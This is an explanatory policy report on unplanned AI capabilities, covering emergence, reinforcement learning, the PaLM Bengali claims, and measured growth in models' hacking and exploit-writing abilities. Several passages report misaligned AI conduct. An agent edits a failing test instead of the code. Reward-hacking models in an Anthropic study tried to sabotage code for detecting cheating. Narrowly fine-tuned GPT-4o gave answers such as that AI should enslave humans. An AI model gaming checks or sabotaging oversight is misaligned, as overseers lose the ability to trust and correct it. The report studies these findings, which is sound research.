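# Unplanned AI capabilities and the regulation of safety-critical sectors

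## What it means to say that AI develops new capabilities on its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes turn out to have abilities that their developers did not plan. For example, a company may train a model to predict text and find that it can also translate, write software or break into computers. Journalists, executives and government officials often describe this as AI developing new capabilities on its own. The description matters in sectors such as aviation, medicine, nuclear power and banking, where a regulator examines what a product does before allowing it into use. That examination goes out of date if the product later acquires new functions by itself, but it was incomplete from the start if the makers failed to find everything the product could already do. People use the same phrase for both situations, and for at least two others.

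In this report, a *capability* is something an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it well, even if it doesn't do it in ordinary use. An *unplanned capability* is one that the developer neither aimed for in training nor listed among the system's functions.

### How a model gets its abilities

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules the machine follows. Today's leading AI models come from deep learning, in which a program learns from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes the procedure. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. During training, an algorithm gives the model an example, checks the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language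 model, the basic task is to predict the next word of a text. Developers repeat this process over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

That first stage, pre-training, produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task. In post-training, developers may train it further on a chosen kind of material, such as radiological images, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as correct answers in mathematics. They then build the model into a product and release it through a website or programming interface, or by letting others download the weights. They monitor its performance after release and update it.

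Developers do not write rules for translating a sentence or finding a bug. They choose the data, the training task and the rewards, and the model's abilities depend on the weights that training produces. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 1*, calls such models "grown, not built". The phrase understates how deliberate each stage is, but it correctly suggests that developers cannot tell what a model can do by inspecting the finished network. They have to test it or watch people use it to find out.

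The *model* is the trained network, and the *system* is the model together with its instructions, tools, data and permissions. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Some additions restrict what a model can do, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, and others let it do more. A model can do the most as part of an *agent*, where the software around it lets it plan, use tools, take in the results and continue over many steps with little supervision.

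Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory and technical documents. They found that laws assign duties based on the boundary between model and system without defining it clearly. That boundary can decide who is liable. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat over obscene material, it blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had added brought out the behaviour. The same distinction helps with any report that "the AI" has a new ability, since either the network changed or someone gave the same network a new tool or a better instruction.

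### The Bengali episode

On 16 April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a long feature on Google's AI work. In the text of the broadcast, which CBS News published as *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the correspondent Scott Pelley says that some AI systems are teaching themselves skills that nobody expected. His example is a Google program that adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, adds that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program can translate "all of Bengali". *Google AI teaches itself Bangla*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, later attributed Pelley's sentence to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which made a journalist's interpretation look like an admission by the company.

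Within days, BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, a language model that Google had shown to developers the year before. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to the Google paper that described PaLM's training data. Bengali made up 0.026% of the 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in that data, or roughly 194 million tokens according to The Daily Beast. PaLM had therefore been trained on a large amount of Bengali before anyone prompted it.

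Google's spokesperson, Jason Post, replied that the company had never denied this. He told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but that nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions, and it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". This claim is narrower and better than the one made on television, but it still needs checking because Pichai went further in 2022, when he told an audience that PaLM had never seen parallel sentences in Bengali and English.

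PaLM's training data did include Bengali. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), two of whom worked at Google, published a search of the data in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. They used a language tagger to find passages that mixed English with another language, and a second program to match sentences that meant the same thing. They counted 826,933 passages in Bengali alone and 43,046 Bengali sentences paired with an English counterpart. Automatic matching makes mistakes, and they checked the mixed passages by hand only for French. But they treated their totals as a lower bound, and the error rate would have to be very high for none of the 43,046 pairs to be real.

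To test whether the stray translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. In a model with one billion weights, removing the translations lowered the score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1, on a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation. In a model eight times larger, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model could still translate from those languages when nearly all the non-English text was removed from its training data. This gives Google's answer some support, because it shows that bigger models can pick up a skill from very little evidence. The experiment does not show how much PaLM's ability to translate Bengali depended on the 43,046 pairs, since the small models could barely translate the rarer languages under any conditions.

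Manyika's remark about prompting has a plainer explanation. With the usual prompt, which names the target language in English, PaLM scored 27.8 out of 100 for English into Bengali on a related measure that counts matching strings of characters, and about a third of its output was not in Bengali. When the researchers wrote the language's name in Bengali script, the score rose to 43.5 and nearly all the output was in the right language. Five worked examples in the prompt raised it to 47.2. The model's weights were the same throughout, and a model learns very little from a prompt of this kind, which mostly makes clear which of the things it can already do the user wants.

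The breadth of the claim was a separate problem. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" could mean and how anyone would test it (AIwire, 2023).

### Four things that the phrase runs together

The argument over PaLM made little progress partly because people used the same name for two different events. In the first, an ability appears in training without anyone aiming at it. Translation in PaLM is an example, if one accepts Google's account of what its engineers set out to do. Such an ability need not be mysterious, and not every ability a model learns is unplanned. The same broadcast featured football-playing robots that worked out their own tactics, but their engineers had set scoring as the goal, so the skill was planned even though nobody programmed the moves. Researchers dispute whether unplanned abilities arrive suddenly as models grow,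 and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that "learning" usually describes them better than "emergence".

The other event is discovery. An ability can be present in a model from the day of release but go unnoticed until somebody finds the right way to ask for it, as when a change of prompt revealed PaLM's Bengali. To the public, a late discovery looks the same as a new skill. Developers search for abilities deliberately through *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, time and computing power to bring out the best performance a model can give. The many people who use a model also find abilities by accident. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that a developer must put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do.

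A system can also acquire an ability after release, and this is the only one of the four events in which the deployed system itself changes. In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the UK government gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that may tailor its answers more closely over time because it learns from each new experience. Developers can make similar changes themselves by training the system further or connecting it to a new database. "On its own" is then the wrong phrase, though the customer may not notice the difference.

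Finally, a system can use an ordinary ability in a way that nobody authorised. Suppose a company asks an agent to get a failing software test to pass and gives it permission to edit files, which is not a new skill, and the agent edits the test instead of the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models now find loopholes in evaluations more often, and agents have since caused incidents outside testing.

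This last case involves *propensity*, what a system tends to do in given circumstances, as distinct from what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but may still assign them by gender or age. A test of its scheduling skill would not reveal this if the test cases left out those factors. Propensities can also affect test scores. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which reading skill alone could not account for a model's results on tests where half the questions had no answer in the passage supplied. The model's tendency to answer without the necessary information helped to predict those results.

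The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models distinguishes capabilities from propensities, according to the law firm BCLP. It lists offensive hacking skill among the capabilities that can create risk, and lawlessness and discriminatory bias among the propensities. Measurements of propensities are still imprecise. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items and label each with the range of a propensity it called for, on a seven-step scale. A second model judged the ranges without seeing those labels. The two models agreed exactly on only 30.5% of the items. On 83.2%, their ranges differed by at most one step at each end.

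### How UK and EU texts word it

The UK government built its 2023 white paper around two characteristics of AI. The first, "adaptivity", means that developers train systems "once or continually", and that through this training the systems often become able to perform "new forms of inference not directly envisioned by their human programmers". The second, "autonomy", means that some systems can make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control. The government gave existing regulators these working descriptions to apply and deliberately avoided a rigid legal definition.

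"Adaptivity" is mostly about training. A model whose weights never change after release still qualifies, because training "once" is enough. But when the white paper justifies its safety principle, it combines adaptivity with autonomy and describes AI as having a "capacity to autonomously develop new capabilities and functions". The government had described autonomy as making decisions, not acquiring skills. A reader who takes the sentence literally will picture a product that changes itself while in use. That fits the chatbot that learns from its customers, but not PaLM, whose new skill came from old training data and a better prompt.

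EU law uses a similar term, "adaptiveness", more narrowly. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that works with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble to the Act, ties adaptiveness to "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use", so the term covers only change after release. The same model can therefore count as adaptive in the UK but not in the EU. Because Article 3(1) says "may", a system that stays fixed after release can still fall within the definition of an AI system. The recital separately notes that a system's objectives may differ from its *intended purpose*, the use for which a product is designed and against which a regulator assesses it, but this concerns unauthorised conduct more than new skills.

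### Why a regulated sector cares

Permission to operate in a safety-critical sector depends on knowing what a product does. Under the UK white paper, AI systems should "reliably function as intended and described", and an unplanned capability is by definition missing from the description. Many such capabilities are harmless, such as a hospital booking assistant's ability to write sonnets. For the others, it matters which of three things happened. The ability may have been present at approval without anyone having aimed for it or noticed it, in which case a longer search might have found it. The product may have changed through self-learning since it was examined. Or an agent may have acted outside its authority, which can happen even when the approval file describes all its abilities correctly.

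Saying that AI develops capabilities on its own also affects who is held responsible for the results. Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes appropriate regulation harder to write and lets companies shift accountability onto the systems. Her point holds even when an ability is a real surprise, because people chose the training data, how long to test the system, and whether it would keep learning after deployment.

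However, a regulator cannot simply ask for a complete list of a model's abilities. The Centre for Future Generations uses lying as an example. A single lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but if it never lies, testers know only how it behaved in those hundred situations, and it might still lie in others. For this reason, the UK's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, declined to designate any AI system as "safe".

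## How abilities appear in training that nobody aimed at

Developers can forecast a model's overall progress much better than its particular abilities. They track overall progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The loss falls in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as developers add computing power, data and weights. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

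Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, give the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights gave the right sum less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. A single task is a tiny part of everything a model might have to write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way, without having shown up in smaller models.

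A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an *emergent ability* as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They collected results from five families of models and plotted the scores against the computing power used in training. On eight tasks, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, scores stayed near chance as computing power increased, then rose well above it. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion weights did no better than chance, while models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

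When performance stays flat as models grow, even their developers can misread the cause. GPT-3 at its largest size scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training task might be the reason. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion weights without the major redesign that GPT-3's developers had proposed. The size at which an ability appears can also vary. In one set of experiments, training a model to follow written instructions made it worse at 8 billion weights and better at 68 billion, but another team soon got the benefit in smaller models of a different design.

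The definition is based on model size, not on what the developers intended. Arithmetic may appear suddenly even if a company aimed for it, and an ability that nobody planned may improve gradually from one model to the next. Sudden and unplanned abilities overlap because, as Wei and colleagues pointed out, pre-training doesn't explicitly include these tasks.

### How the scoring rule can produce a jump

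In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
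|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a question takes ten steps and only fully correct answers count, a model that improves from 50% to 80% on single steps raises its test score from about zero to just 11%. Improving from 80% to 95% on single steps then adds 49 points. On a test with only 100 questions, the model at 50% would most likely score exactly zero and appear to have no ability. Gaps between model sizes make the jump look even sharper. GPT-3, for example, came in no size between 13 billion and 175 billion weights.

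Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real models don't get each step right independently of the others, so they checked the idea on actual outputs. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many symbols would have to change to make each answer right, the scores improved smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers fully correct, more often than chance would explain.

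"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two of its 39 scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the sudden jumps in multiple-choice performance disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

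Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, small models already assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred in tasks where a model only has to choose a label. The LaMDA result weakens that argument, because multiple-choice scoring also gives no partial credit.

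A sudden jump in ability can still harm someone who relies on the answer. If a program gets nine out of ten steps right when calculating a drug dose, the dose is still wrong. Breaking into a computer network, the skill for which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became known, also takes a chain of steps that must all work. If one version of a product completes a ten-step task one time in a thousand and the next version completes it six times in ten, the customer has gained a new function, even if performance on each step improved smoothly.

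A regulator could use a smooth measure to see the change coming, but only if someone knows which task to break into steps and tests the smaller models on it. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for arithmetic because others had already found the jump. Nobody can track an ability this way before someone has thought of it.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Because the first study used an artificial task and the second a small model, they show that real jumps can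 happen but not how often they happen in large models.

### Why an ability might appear suddenly

One explanation is that an ability consists of simpler skills that a model learns separately and only later combines. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this on three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights. One skill was to move the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other was to add three to the first digit. After training on each skill separately, all three models could do either one almost perfectly. Qu then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 150 problems that mixed the two skills in sequences of two to four steps, and every model failed all 9,600 attempts.

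The *p*<sup>10</sup> calculation would have predicted near-perfect scores here, since the models were near-perfect on each step. But they lacked the ability to go from one step to the next. After training on only 300 examples of mixed sequences, the three models solved 19%, 75% and 96% of the problems on a single attempt. Qu also trained versions on only one of the skills plus the 300 mixed examples. These scored about zero when tested on the missing skill alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions. Testing skills one at a time can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability.

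Another candidate is *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network got almost all of the training problems right in under 1,000 training steps, but it showed little sign of success on the other half until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get them right. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a similar network that had learned modular addition. It had gradually formed a mechanism for applying the general rule while its score on new problems was still poor, and the score rose sharply as the network discarded what it had memorised.

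It is uncertain how far this applies to full-size language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that performance on new problems can change after the loss has levelled off, so measuring the loss is not enough to find out. Frequent testing is expensive because developers have to train the model to follow instructions before they can test it properly.

A third account ties abilities to a model's loss rather than its size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared *checkpoints*, the saved versions of a model from different points in its training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, models of three sizes scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with two continuous measures, the probability of the right answer and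 the Brier score. This is some of the best evidence that scoring rules don't explain every jump. However, loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so a regulator couldn't apply the 2.2 threshold to another company's model. The account is also hard to reconcile with grokking, in which an ability appears after the training loss has stopped changing.

Finally, whether a model learns an ability depends partly on chance. Developers start training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks, models that differed only in their seed split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. Larger models learned the task more often. The success rate across many models may therefore rise gradually with size, even when training only one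 model at each size shows a sudden jump. The split remained when the researchers used continuous measures.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked how abilities appeared during training in Pythia, a set of openly available language models. It covered five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned which earlier words to use for the task. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but a company that trains its largest model only once cannot tell from that run whether an ability was bound to appear at that size or depended on the seed.

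### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a problem. Researchers disagree about whether this creates abilities or only makes a model use existing ones more reliably. The answer affects where safety testers should look, because if all of a model's abilities come from pre-training, a long enough search of the base model would find them.

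The usual experiment measures pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained one when *k* is large.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could account for some of this, so the researchers read the reasoning behind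 correct answers to very hard problems on an easier test. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

Training can change a model surprisingly little. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on 120 problems from AIME, a demanding American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, and used the trained model's token only where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model scored almost the same, 61.6% and 61.4%.

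Training taught the model more than verbal habits. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted that word into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, the score fell to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when checking is worthwhile.

The evidence that models already had the ability before training is even stronger for easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also found that longer training could modestly improve reasoning beyond what the base model could already do.

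Researchers on the other side mostly use artificial tasks, where they know exactly what a model had learned before the experiment. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, started with a model that had learned several separate ways to transform a string of characters. With reinforcement learning, the model learned combinations it had never seen, went on to combine more than two transformations, and applied the skill to a different task for which it knew only the basic steps. Next-word training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

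Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built a small environment of symbol-rewriting rules in which they could check every step the model wrote, but they rewarded only the final answer. The model first became better at single steps and then merged several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model could reach valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. The starting model may therefore already have had some of this ability, but solutions that rare are absent for most practical purposes.

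*KARL* (2026) reports a similar gap for an agent that searches for information. After reinforcement learning, the agent solved problems in two attempts that its base model could not solve in sixteen. This is weaker evidence because sixteen attempts are few. Zhang and colleagues' trained model also had a clear lead at sixteen attempts but had lost it by 256 attempts.

Some of the conflict may come from the order of training. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to its early checkpoints. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, and the model also solved more problems when it had 32 attempts. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues described appeared only when the model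 had first been trained on written solutions to the same problems. Some of the earliest runs did not improve, depending on the seed, and the reported scores exclude those runs.

Bansal and colleagues also found that adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to pre-training increased the gains from reinforcement learning on harder problems far more than making the model four times larger. The results of reinforcement learning therefore depend partly on data the developer chose much earlier, possibly for other reasons.

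Attempts to teach models to combine skills have also failed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning mostly could not solve problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended short combinations to longer ones, but did not help a model that had seen no combinations.

Qu's experiment suggests why the results differ. When Qu applied reinforcement learning to the three models that knew both digit skills but had never mixed them, two stayed at zero and the third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, rose to 48%. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model can only strengthen successes that occur, and those few successes were enough. A hundred mixed examples gave the other two their first successes,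 and reinforcement learning then raised one from 6% to 45% and the other from 5% to 31%.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues for a compatible view, in which rewards alone change how likely a model is to use behaviour it can already reach, but rewards combined with search, interaction or new information can bring new behaviour within reach. That would help explain why the search agent in *KARL* gained so much. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that longer training and interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found. Most of these experiments used small models and short training, so they are weaker evidence about the much longer runs at leading companies.

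For a safety tester, the success rate matters more than the dispute. Many tests would record a model that solves six problems in 2,000, with 64 attempts at each, as having no ability, yet training raised its success rate to about half. Even a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may already have the capability, provided that the user can recognise the right answer. Someone with a program that checks each attempt can use such a model, but a nurse or bank clerk who asks once cannot.

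### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Training can also change what a model tends to do on subjects far from the training material. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. When asked a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, the trained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions.

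The researchers ran a control in which the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the trained model did not give harmful answers elsewhere. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the intention behind the code, not just the code itself. GPT-4o could already have written a sentence about enslaving humans before this training, so the training changed its propensities, not its capabilities.

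Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples deliberately, but a model can also learn bad behavior from its rewards. Under reinforcement learning, some models learn to cheat on their tasks, for instance by making a test program report success when the problem is unsolved. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

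Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misconduct, even though the model kept cheating. As in the security class result, the model's conduct elsewhere depended on what the act meant in context. Anthropic's researchers had planted the documents and picked tasks that the model could exploit, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary products. But a hospital or bank that retrains a model for one narrow job would be unwise to test it only on that job.

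### Whether "emergence" is the right word

Researchers use "emergent" for sudden jumps as models get larger, abilities that nobody trained for, and unexpected changes in behavior. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, think this usage is far too loose. In physics, emergence means that a simpler description becomes available at a higher level. For example, an engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden or surprising.

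By that standard, a test score cannot establish that an ability is emergent, however steep the curve. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once the programmer adds its last part. Its performance then jumps, but the jump does not make the ability emergent. To call a network's ability emergent, they would want evidence from inside the network that it had formed a compact internal model and was using it. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But another study described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relies on it to choose moves is weak.

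A stricter definition would not make any ability easier to foresee, and a regulator has to deal with a surprising new function whatever researchers call it. The criticism about evidence is more useful. Krakauer and colleagues point out that claims about untrained abilities assume the ability is general and new, the model did not memorise it, simpler models lack it, and nobody could have predicted it from the training data. They found that nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions. For example, only people with access to PaLM's training data could check whether the model had already seen Bengali translations.

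## How far such abilities can be predicted, judged by the record in hacking

Hacking is a good area for testing claims that AI abilities arrive unexpectedly, because success is easy to check and researchers have given the same tasks to successive models. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software, and an *exploit* is a working method of taking advantage of it.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but limited access to selected companies and open-source developers because the model was so good at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to do this. They attributed the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software.

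The word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training. Anthropic trains its models to program, and nobody outside the company can check how much security material the training data contained. But its account has some outside support. If the skill comes with general progress, rival companies should reach it at about the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, also tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Anthropic's model. AISI counts both models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began.

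### What the tests measured

Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a test of whether its models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found many ways to crash Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in the next version. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and allowed five attempts at each, 250 in all, to turn a crash into an exploit that copied a secret file. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

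The test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had left out several of the browser's normal defences. The 181 exploits also varied little, because almost every success relied on the same two flaws, according to the model's system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests before release. When the researchers removed those two, full exploits fell to 4.4% of attempts, according to *Firefox 147*, an unofficial summary of the card. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2%. Mythos Preview used four different flaws across the two versions of the test, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

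The scoring rule matters here, as it did for arithmetic. The success rate rose from under 1% to 72% if only full exploits are counted, and from about 15% to 84% if partial control is counted as well. The gain is still large under the second rule, but the lower-scoring model now appears to have had some ability.

A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where a tester can feed data into a program, and Anthropic graded the worst crash it caused on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the first two tiers, slightly more than double the count for either of the other models, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took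 complete control of ten fully patched programs, while the other two models never reached tier 5.

Both of these were Anthropic's own tests. Researchers at several universities, with contributions from AI companies, built a larger test, ExploitGym, from 898 repaired flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours, with security defences switched off, to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including successes that used a different flaw from the one supplied raises the totals to 226 and 36.

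Mythos Preview failed most of the tasks, but many may be impossible to solve. The test's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack.

### A jump or a trend

AISI tracks progress by the length of the tasks a model can handle. It estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task in a set of hacking exercises, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024.

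The revision makes a big difference to a forecast. If the length doubles every eight months, it grows about 2.8 times in a year, compared with about 5.9 times if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. By a rough calculation, growth at the faster rate from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have reached about 40 minutes by April 2026, but Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more every time. The Institute could not tell how far ahead of the trend the model was, because it had no task longer than 12 hours. It also could not say whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

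These estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, which understates what newer models can do. But leaving out any single model moved the doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from tests of general software work run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

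The research organisation Epoch AI used another method. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index. Indexes of this kind borrow from the statistics of school examinations, where pupils who sat different papers have to go on one scale. In the usual form, a model with capability *C*, taking a test of difficulty *D*, has an expected score of

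1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *a* sets how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

The formula also shows why easy tests hide progress. If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%, one 2 points above it should score 88%, and one 4 points above it should score 98%. The first 2-point gain in capability raises the score by 38 percentage points, and the second raises it by only 10. Several early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used tests on which both models scored near the top. Some also used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5 in capability.

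Epoch AI drew a straight line through the best models since early 2025 and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

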